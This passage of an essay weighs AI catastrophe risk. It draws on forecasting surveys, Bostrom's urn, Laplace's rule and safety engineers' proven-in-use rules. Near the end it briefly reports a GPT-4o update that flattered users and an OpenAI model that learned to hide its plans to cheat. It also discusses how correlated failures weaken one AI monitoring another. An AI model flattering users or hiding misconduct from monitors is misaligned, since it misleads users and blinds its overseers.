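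These results are much weaker evidence about risk. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in cheap green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, but their forecasts on those questions were less accurate. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought a future disaster was, so the results so far give no reason to adopt either the optimists' or the pessimists' risk estimates.

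Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and Alexander's rock would have done well for the same reason.

Faster progress could still change the risk estimates indirectly. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who now expect AI to advance sooner therefore have a reason to worry more than they did in 2022. But the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters' under the same assumption, so the two groups must also disagree about how dangerous such an AI would be.

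### Forecasts since 2025

In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders predicted when they warned of imminent superintelligence.

One of those forecasts shows how a base rate can lose its relevance. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the panel's answers from August and September of that year, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Many of those who gave low figures pointed out that only one of the seven had been solved in 25 years. They also cited the prize rules, which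 require at least two years between publication and an award. Those who gave high figures mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI had fundamentally changed the situation.

The base rate measures how quickly human mathematicians solved these problems, so it becomes much less relevant once machines can work on them too. Predicting that AI will be safe because there have been no past catastrophes has the same weakness if AI can cause harm in ways earlier technologies couldn't. But AI has a particular advantage in mathematics because it can check its own work, so progress there doesn't show what AI will do with more power or how well people will control it.

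The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panellists' answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. In 2025, superforecasters most often expected AI to be as important by 2040 as the leading technology of a decade, such as credit cards. They now most often expect it to match the leading technology of a century, such as electricity. They also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do, although in 2022 superforecasters were the more cautious group about AI progress.

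In May and June 2026, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) considered how the speed of AI progress would affect the risk of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance that it causes a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work, the estimate is 10%. Counting only these two scenarios, the risk is roughly 3.6% for someone who thinks the faster one is 20% likely, and 8.4% for someone who thinks it is 80% likely. We can't tell from these answers whether experts have become more worried since 2022, because the panel and the questions are different.

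The panel expected smaller disasters to come sooner. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave 62%. Some participants thought that such events would lead governments to act before anything much worse happened.

The rapid progress that worries the panel could also bring large benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a possible ten-year increase in life expectancy. In the spring survey, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

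## Carrying the record from past inventions to a new one

People have survived gunpowder, the steam engine and, so far, the hydrogen bomb. We can conclude from this that they will probably survive AI only if we treat inventions as draws from one pool, with each safe draw as evidence about what remains. Forecasters who start from a base rate make the same assumption. Whether it is reasonable depends on how similar the inventions are and which ones we include.

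### When the order of inventions matters

Random draws from a pool are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made exchangeability central to his theory of probability, which treats all probabilities as personal degrees of belief. According to the philosopher Donald Gillies's chapter *The subjective theory*, de Finetti needed exchangeability to explain probabilities that look objective, such as the chance that a uranium atom decays within a year.

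Suppose we have a list of 100 inventions in order, from the plough to a machine that designs viruses, and we learn only that exactly one of them caused a catastrophe. Someone who thinks of inventions as exchangeable would give each a 1% chance of having caused it, but most people would suspect one near the end of the list.

*Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) introduces de Finetti's proof that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of yes-or-no cases reasons as if each case were a toss of the same bent coin. The person doesn't know how bent the coin is, so each toss is a clue to the next. The theorem describes people who already judge inventions to be like tosses of one coin, but it doesn't show that this judgment is correct.

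A trend towards greater power would make that judgement wrong. Suppose the chance of catastrophe doubles with every ten inventions and reaches 1% at the 100th. The chance that all 100 are safe is then 86%, but the chance that at least one of the next 30 causes a catastrophe is 66%. Suppose instead that the first invention has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the risk halves with every ten, perhaps because people get better at handling new technology. The chance of 100 safe inventions is still 86%, because the same 100 probabilities are in the opposite order, but the chance of a catastrophe among the next 30 is only about one in 8,000. We can't tell from a record of 100 safe inventions which of these histories we are in.

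The most destructive weapons have become more powerful. The hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in March 1954, less than nine years after Hiroshima, was equivalent to about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs. It is less clear that individuals and small groups can do more damage than they used to. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle was about as lethal per dollar as a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. This is a good reason not to take the trend for granted, though data on past attacks would not show a new capability until somebody used it.

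### Bostrom's urn

Hanson was replying to a draft of Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the best-known account of inventions as draws from a pool. The paper compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom writes that nobody has drawn a black ball so far because "we have just been lucky", not because of careful or wise policy.

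Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. When Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

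Szilard could not have explained the danger to other physicists without spreading the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but some of the students it sent home would have worked out why, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. Plenty of glass and batteries would have remained after a ban on both. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

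Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world greatly strengthens its policing and global governance. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

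The thought experiment shows that people can survive a discovery without having handled it wisely, but not how lucky they were. If a well-informed physicist in 1933 should have put the chance of easy nuclear bombs at one in 1,000, surviving the discovery took very little luck. It took a good deal of luck if the right figure was one in three.

A mistake that physicists actually made gives Bostrom better evidence of luck. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. Before a test in 1954, they calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion. As Bostrom remarks, it was fortunate that they got the second calculation wrong and not the first. The two mistakes might not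 have been equally easy to make, but the one in 1954 shows that experts can be confident and still overlook something important about a new technology.

Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand a process can search for dangerous arrangements. This is his answer to optimists who might say that if some process could easily wreck the planet, it would already have occurred naturally during the past few billion years.

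Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once a chemist learned to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, a fire could spread across the sand and burn everything in its path. He has not done the detailed calculations, so the planet may be impossible. If it is possible, its inhabitants would have a perfect fire safety record until they learned enough chemistry to start a fire that could destroy them.

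### Defences, choices and surveillance

The danger of a technology depends on what else people have, whereas the simplest version of the urn gives every ball a fixed colour. Nielsen points out that fire is much easier to deal with in a society that has fire-resistant materials and firefighters. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written for a contest for criticisms of effective altruism, uses this to argue for faster progress. An engineered virus might be a black ball today but only a grey one if cheap, effective vaccines came first. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, drawing many balls at once makes it more likely that the antidote will arrive in time.

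The benefit of drawing more balls at once may be small. If an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and its antidote, and we draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If we draw ten at a time, this still happens about 45% of the time. The essay adds that faster progress would shorten the wait for an antidote after a black ball appears. That is true if the wait is mostly for research, but less so if a factory needs a year to make enough vaccine. The argument also assumes that the antidotes exist, and Bostrom thinks there may never be one for nuclear weapons.

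The urn also leaves out people's choices about what to develop. Bostrom acknowledges this and suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour before anyone draws them. He recommends "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify the risk of making bomb material easier to produce.

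The *Enlightenment Values* essay replies that what we can tell about an invention in advance is a poor guide to its distant effects, since nobody would have recognised quantum mechanics as dangerous before nuclear weapons. It also warns that a ban on laser enrichment would mainly stop companies that want to generate electricity, while North Korea would ignore it. These difficulties are real, but they are reasons for choosing carefully which technologies to develop rather than developing them at random.

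People's choices make the past record harder to interpret, whichever side cites it. If people avoided some dangerous inventions, the record looks better than it would if inventions had come at random, and it will stay good only if people keep avoiding dangerous ones. But people also look for dangerous inventions on purpose, as the United States did when it spent more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars on developing the atomic bomb.

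In the most controversial part of his paper, Bostrom argues that general protection from black balls would require states that can stop almost any individual from preparing an attack, and some form of global governance that can restrain states. In one scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

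The *Enlightenment Values* essay objects that states have committed many of the deadliest acts in history against their own people, and that a global surveillance state could itself cause a catastrophe. Hanson wants researchers to look for unfamiliar dangers of stronger government as well as unfamiliar benefits. Bostrom grants that such a surveillance system could help despots and that a world government could permanently stop political progress. He presents his argument as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, without claiming that it outweighs the reasons against them.

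These are strong objections to building the system, but they give us no reason to think that every possible invention is safe.

### What Laplace's rule implies

If we set these complications aside and treat inventions as exchangeable, we can apply Laplace's rule. After 100 safe inventions, it gives a 1/102 chance, or about 1%, that the next one causes a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of the next 100 does is 100/201, or about 50%.

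Counting inventions more finely doesn't remove the danger. If we divide the same history into 1,000 safe inventions, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe falls to 0.1%. But a finer count also means more future inventions, and the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 causes a catastrophe is again about 50%.

Suppose instead that we count only inventions that could have killed a large share of humanity, and that there have been three, perhaps nuclear weapons, engineered germs and the chemicals that destroy ozone. Laplace's rule then gives the next such technology a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption, and using the Jeffreys prior lowers it to 12.5%. Counting all three as safe is also generous, since nuclear weapons and engineered germs could still cause a catastrophe.

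| Past cases counted | Number of safe cases | Chance that the next one causes a catastrophe | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inventions, finely divided | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Major inventions | 100 | 1% | 9% |
| Technologies that could have killed a large share of humanity | 3 | 20% | 71% |
| Machines more capable than people | 0 | 50% | 91% |

The last row contains no evidence, so its 50% comes entirely from Laplace's starting assumption. A pessimist who says that AI is unprecedented therefore can't cite that figure as a finding from history.

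Laplace knew that his rule was only for people with no other information. From 5,000 years of sunrises he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, and critics have mocked him for it ever since. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that they usually leave out Laplace's next remark, that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's work on the same problem, also warned that such calculations suppose "a previous total ignorance of nature". We know much less about technology than about the sun, but we do know that some inventions, such as the bicycle, can't kill a billion people.

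The rule also makes it very hard to conclude that there are no black balls. If we have drawn 100 safe balls from an urn of 10,000, the chance that all the others are safe is 101/10,001, or about 1%. The philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to this kind of result in 1918, and Zabell reports that people saw it as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction with probabilities. But the chance is so low mainly because Laplace's assumption puts the initial probability of no black balls at only 1 in 10,001. Someone who starts with a probability of 50%, and treats all other mixtures as equally likely, will be 99% sure after the same 100 draws that there are no black balls. The same record can therefore make Bostrom's hypothesis look almost certain or very unlikely, depending on what we assumed before the first draw.

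### Choosing the reference class

The estimates in the table range from 0.1% to 50% because AI belongs to several reference classes. The difficulty of choosing between them is known as the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that a version of it affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief, although many philosophers thought it affected only those who define probability as frequency. A forecaster who calls 5% a personal estimate still has to decide which past cases should inform it.

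To use the class that reflects all the relevant evidence, we have to know which evidence is relevant. Hájek says in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (2023) that this is unclear unless we already have some probabilities. If we include every known fact about AI, the class will contain only AI and there will be no past cases to count.

Insurers handle the reference class problem because they make many predictions and can check them. If drivers of sports cars crash more often than their ages would suggest, an insurer can take the type of car into account. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish between making many such predictions together and estimating a single probability. Making many predictions eases the problem, but statistics alone can't determine the probability of one particular event, such as the first development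 of AI far more capable than people.

Since no class is clearly right, it makes sense to try several and see how much the answer changes. This also makes it harder for either side to choose a class because it gives a convenient answer. The *Enlightenment Values* essay considers one black ball per 500 million white ones a reasonable upper limit. We can get such a low figure from the record only by counting an enormous number of minor inventions, almost none of which could have caused a catastrophe.

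Pessimists can point to the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, or to the peoples of the Americas, for whom Bostrom says European ships and weapons could count as a black ball. Those cases involve a more capable rival, but nobody had designed or trained that rival. Pessimists who count the extinct mammals should also count the dogs, rats and pigeons that have flourished among people.

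We can then give more weight to classes that resemble AI in whatever would cause or prevent a catastrophe. Many people feared both bicycles and AI, but this similarity matters little because public fear is weak evidence of how many people a technology could kill. Engineered germs resemble AI in a more relevant way, because both might spread without further help from whoever released them. If we give three-quarters of the weight to the 100 major inventions and one-quarter to the three most dangerous technologies, the estimated risk is about 6%. Reversing the weights raises it to about 15%. The weights are judgements, but stating them lets other people see what the disagreement is about. Zabell, quoted by the reviewer Dennis Lomas, similarly says that people often propose the assumptions behind such inferences in the abstract, but that we can judge the inferences reasonably only in particular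 situations.

Evidence about AI itself should count for more as it accumulates. De Finetti used to ask his students to give odds on Italian football matches, and invited the porter to join in. Gillies reports that the porter nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

The same can happen with AI. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%, and both then see evidence that is 100 times as likely if the system is safe as if it would cause a catastrophe. Their estimates fall to about 0.01% and 0.25%. If the evidence is equally strong in the other direction, their estimates rise to about 50% and 96%. The forecasters still disagree, but each has learned far more from the evidence than from the choice of class. If the evidence were only twice as likely from a safe system, the estimates would fall only to about 0.5% and 11%, and the choice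 of class would still matter a great deal.

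## What safety engineers require before relying on a track record

AI's own record so far is one kind of evidence about whether it will be safe. Safety engineers have explicit rules for using such records, because manufacturers often want to use a component that has worked well for years in a system where its failure could kill somebody. The best-known rules are in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. They let a company use a component that was not developed to the standard, provided it is "proven in use".

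### The rules for "proven in use"

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009) contains an early edition of the rules. Software qualifies if its specification has not changed, it has been in use for at least a year in different applications, and it has had no safety-related failures. Its users must know which functions past use has exercised, log every version, and explain how they detect failures. Even then, the record is rarely enough by itself.

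Suppose a component includes a routine that detects hardware faults, and no hardware has failed during the component's years of service. Those years are evidence that the rest of the component works, but not that the routine works, because it has never had a fault to detect.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) adds that users need evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) uses the Ariane 5 rocket to show that a change of environment can invalidate a good record. Its engineers reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, and they tested it less because of that record. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. On its first flight, in June 1996, this produced a number too large for the software to handle, and the rocket was lost.

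Conditions can also change while a machine stays in the same place. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. New operators typed too slowly to trigger it, so the machine became more dangerous as they gained practice.

The rule about detecting failures is harder to satisfy than it looks. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, imagines a temperature sensor whose software has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. Extreme heat sometimes caused errors, but operators then shut down the plant, which restarted the software. The manufacturer sells the sensor, with a newer chip, to a plant that runs at those temperatures every day. There, errors accumulate until the log meant to record them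 overflows and crashes the software, about once every two weeks. The old record was good partly because the operators' shutdowns kept restarting the software.

Ladkin was criticising the standard's 2010 edition, which accepted conditions of use that were only "sufficiently similar". A later specification, IEC (2016), covers proven-in-use claims for existing software only at the two lowest of the standard's four safety levels.

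### How much failure-free operation is enough

The lowest level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 34 devices can accumulate in about a year. The highest level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, so showing that a system meets it would take 300 million failure-free hours.

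Airliners need even more reliable systems. Regulators want catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in any one system, and each aircraft has many systems.

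In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies together would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

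Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Frequent faults show up first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had fallen each time programmers removed a bug, and assumed the trend would continue. If it did, reaching the required reliability would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

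Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a perfect record implies about the future. Like Laplace's rule, their formula assumes a constant but unknown failure rate and no initial opinion about it. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After ten good years, the chance of one more is 91%, of ten more 50%, and of 100 more 9%. So unless we have other reasons to trust the system, its record supports confidence over a future period no longer than the record itself.

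The assumption of a constant failure rate can also be wrong. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each doesn't show that any of them can run for two hours. They therefore doubt that statistics from past use can establish that software is safe.

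### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know something about a system before it runs, perhaps because they have checked its design. But few could honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate, as an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which needs much less information. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an engineer might say only, "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". Many ways of assigning those probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the most pessimistic answer.

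Suppose engineers are 50% confident that a program has no dangerous faults, and have no idea how often it would fail if it had some. The program then runs for a year without failing. In the worst case, a faulty program would fail often enough to threaten the second year, but not so often that the first year would have exposed it. The most pessimistic answer comes from a failure rate that gives a faulty program a 41% chance of surviving each year. The chance of a second good year is then

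(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41²) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41) = 83%.

Any other failure rate gives a higher figure, so 83% is a guaranteed minimum if the initial 50% confidence was justified and the failure rate is constant. Engineers who began with 90% confidence would get a minimum of 97%. Engineers who began with no confidence would get no guaranteed minimum, however long the program had run.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) acknowledges that nobody expects driving software to be free of faults, so for cars the researchers start from confidence that the failure rate is low. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), strong initial confidence can reduce the required test miles to a feasible number. But that confidence needs its own evidence, such as an analysis of the design.

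The same reasoning limits what an old version's record can show about its replacement. Schäbe and Braband note that under the strict rules, even a program with a bug fixed usually counts as a different component. Most fixes are improvements, but a fix can also introduce a new fault. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one is. If we assume that a worse version would certainly fail, the new version's chance of a good first year is at least 0.9 × 83%, or 75%. Running the old version for another century could not raise that minimum above 90%, which would require evidence about the change itself.

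*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that applies these ideas to self-driving cars. In one approach, "confidence bootstrapping", a company starts with a small amount of driving and expands it as safe miles accumulate. This limits the potential harm while the company knows least about how safe its cars are.

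### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of no deaths in 275 million miles is 5%. A fleet that drove this far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Paddock said at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles (Fortune, 2016).

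Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in July. Its cars had been in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. With so few crashes, luck could explain part of the difference, but by a rough calculation the true reduction is very likely at least 85%. Crashes causing any injury were 82% less common than with human drivers.

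Yet Waymo has not passed Kalra and Paddock's test. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers.

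The company also combines miles from many versions of its software, while a strict proven-in-use rule would restart the count with each version. The comparison leaves out freeways and snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped. A good record in Phoenix is therefore weaker evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

These limits matter less for injuries than for deaths, because injuries are common enough to count. Waymo's record is excellent evidence that its recent software causes fewer injuries than human drivers do on the streets where it operates. Many of the mistakes that injure people could also kill them, so the software probably causes fewer deaths there too, though this is an inference rather than a count of deaths.

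An average can also hide who bears the risk, as the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list. For example, a fleet could save many drunk drivers while hitting more pedestrians. In Waymo's case, crashes that injure pedestrians are 93% less common, so the risk has not shifted to them.

### Applying the rules to AI

| Condition | From past technologies to AI | From one AI model to the next |
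|---|---|---|
| Same design | No | Partly, since the methods are similar but the training is new |
| Same conditions of use | No | Partly, since new abilities lead to new uses |
| Enough operating time | For common harms at most | For common harms only |
| Reliable detection of failures | Partly | Partly |

Engineers would not accept a steam engine's record as proof that a reactor was safe, so the track-record argument fails the first two conditions. Its defenders could answer that they rely on the process by which societies learn to handle inventions. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar argument, that a new program is reliable because its development method has worked before. They accept it only when the old and new products are very similar, and they found no convincing way to measure similarity even between two computer programs. Under Laplace's rule, a short list of past successes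 would also give only modest confidence that the next attempt will succeed.

Successive AI models are much more alike, because developers often reuse the same methods and serve the same customers. But *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that the proven-in-use rules require identical software on an identical chip and a long history, such as a year, which would prevent developers from quickly improving a model by retraining it. Many AI models would be out of date before they qualified.

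A change to a familiar model can make it worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which people had used for almost a year. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's evaluations and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and late 2026, people had an enormous number of conversations with chatbots. Those conversations are good evidence about mistakes that a model makes often. They are weaker evidence about agents that work for days without supervision, for the same reason that a million one-hour runs don't show what happens in the second hour.

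This record contains real harms, including the cyberattacks that Anthropic reported, but no catastrophe. If we treat each year as an independent test, four years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual probability above about 53%. Even that overstates the evidence for safety, because no AI is known to have had the power to kill a large share of humanity. AI's restraint with that power is untested, like the routine that never had to handle a hardware fault. People have also been able to correct or withdraw models that misbehaved, much as the operators in Ladkin's story kept shutting down the plant.

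Failures are also hard to detect. When OpenAI's model learned to hide its plans to cheat, a developer who counted only the cheating it mentioned would have recorded a decrease.

### Adopting technology without proof

Optimists can reply that society adopts most technologies without such proof and has usually benefited. People began riding bicycles and using telephones without waiting for millions of failure-free hours. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting until they are much safer.

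Aviation is an even better example for the optimists. Regulators couldn't prove that flight software met the one-in-a-billion target, so they approved it based on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini considered this insufficient, but airliners have depended on such software since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, and flying has become much safer over that time.

Aviation's failures have been terrible but limited. Boeing's 737 had been in service for decades when the company added new flight-control software to the 737 MAX. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed it. Society could adopt the MAX without proof that it was safe, then discover the mistake and correct it, but only after those people had died.

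How well this works depends on how much harm one failure can do. Suppose people would accept an average of 100 deaths a year from a technology in return for its benefits. The rule of three then gives the record they would need to be 95% confident of staying within that limit:

| Deaths from one failure | Acceptable frequency | Failure-free time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times a year | 11 days |
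| 1,000 | Once in 10 years | 30 years |
| 1 million | Once in 10,000 years | 30,000 years |
| 1 billion | Once in 10 million years | 30 million years |

The optimists' reply works for harms in the first row and often for those in the second, where people can learn from a failure and may accept some risk while they wait for evidence. It doesn't work for the last two rows, because no society can collect a long enough record and the first failure could be the catastrophe. Even if we accepted 100,000 deaths a year instead of 100, the wait in the last row would still be 30,000 years. We can't shorten it by testing many copies at once, as we can with cars, because we have only one civilisation.

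When a failure could cause great harm, engineers try to avoid needing near-perfect components. Littlewood and Strigini describe British guidelines under which nuclear engineers could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection also had to have separate safety systems.

Ridley's proposal to use one AI to catch another follows the same principle, but it works only if the two AIs tend to fail on different occasions. In a 1986 experiment that Daniels and Tudor describe, separate teams wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. If two AIs each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. If the second AI instead misses a tenth of the actions that the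 first one misses, both will miss one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.
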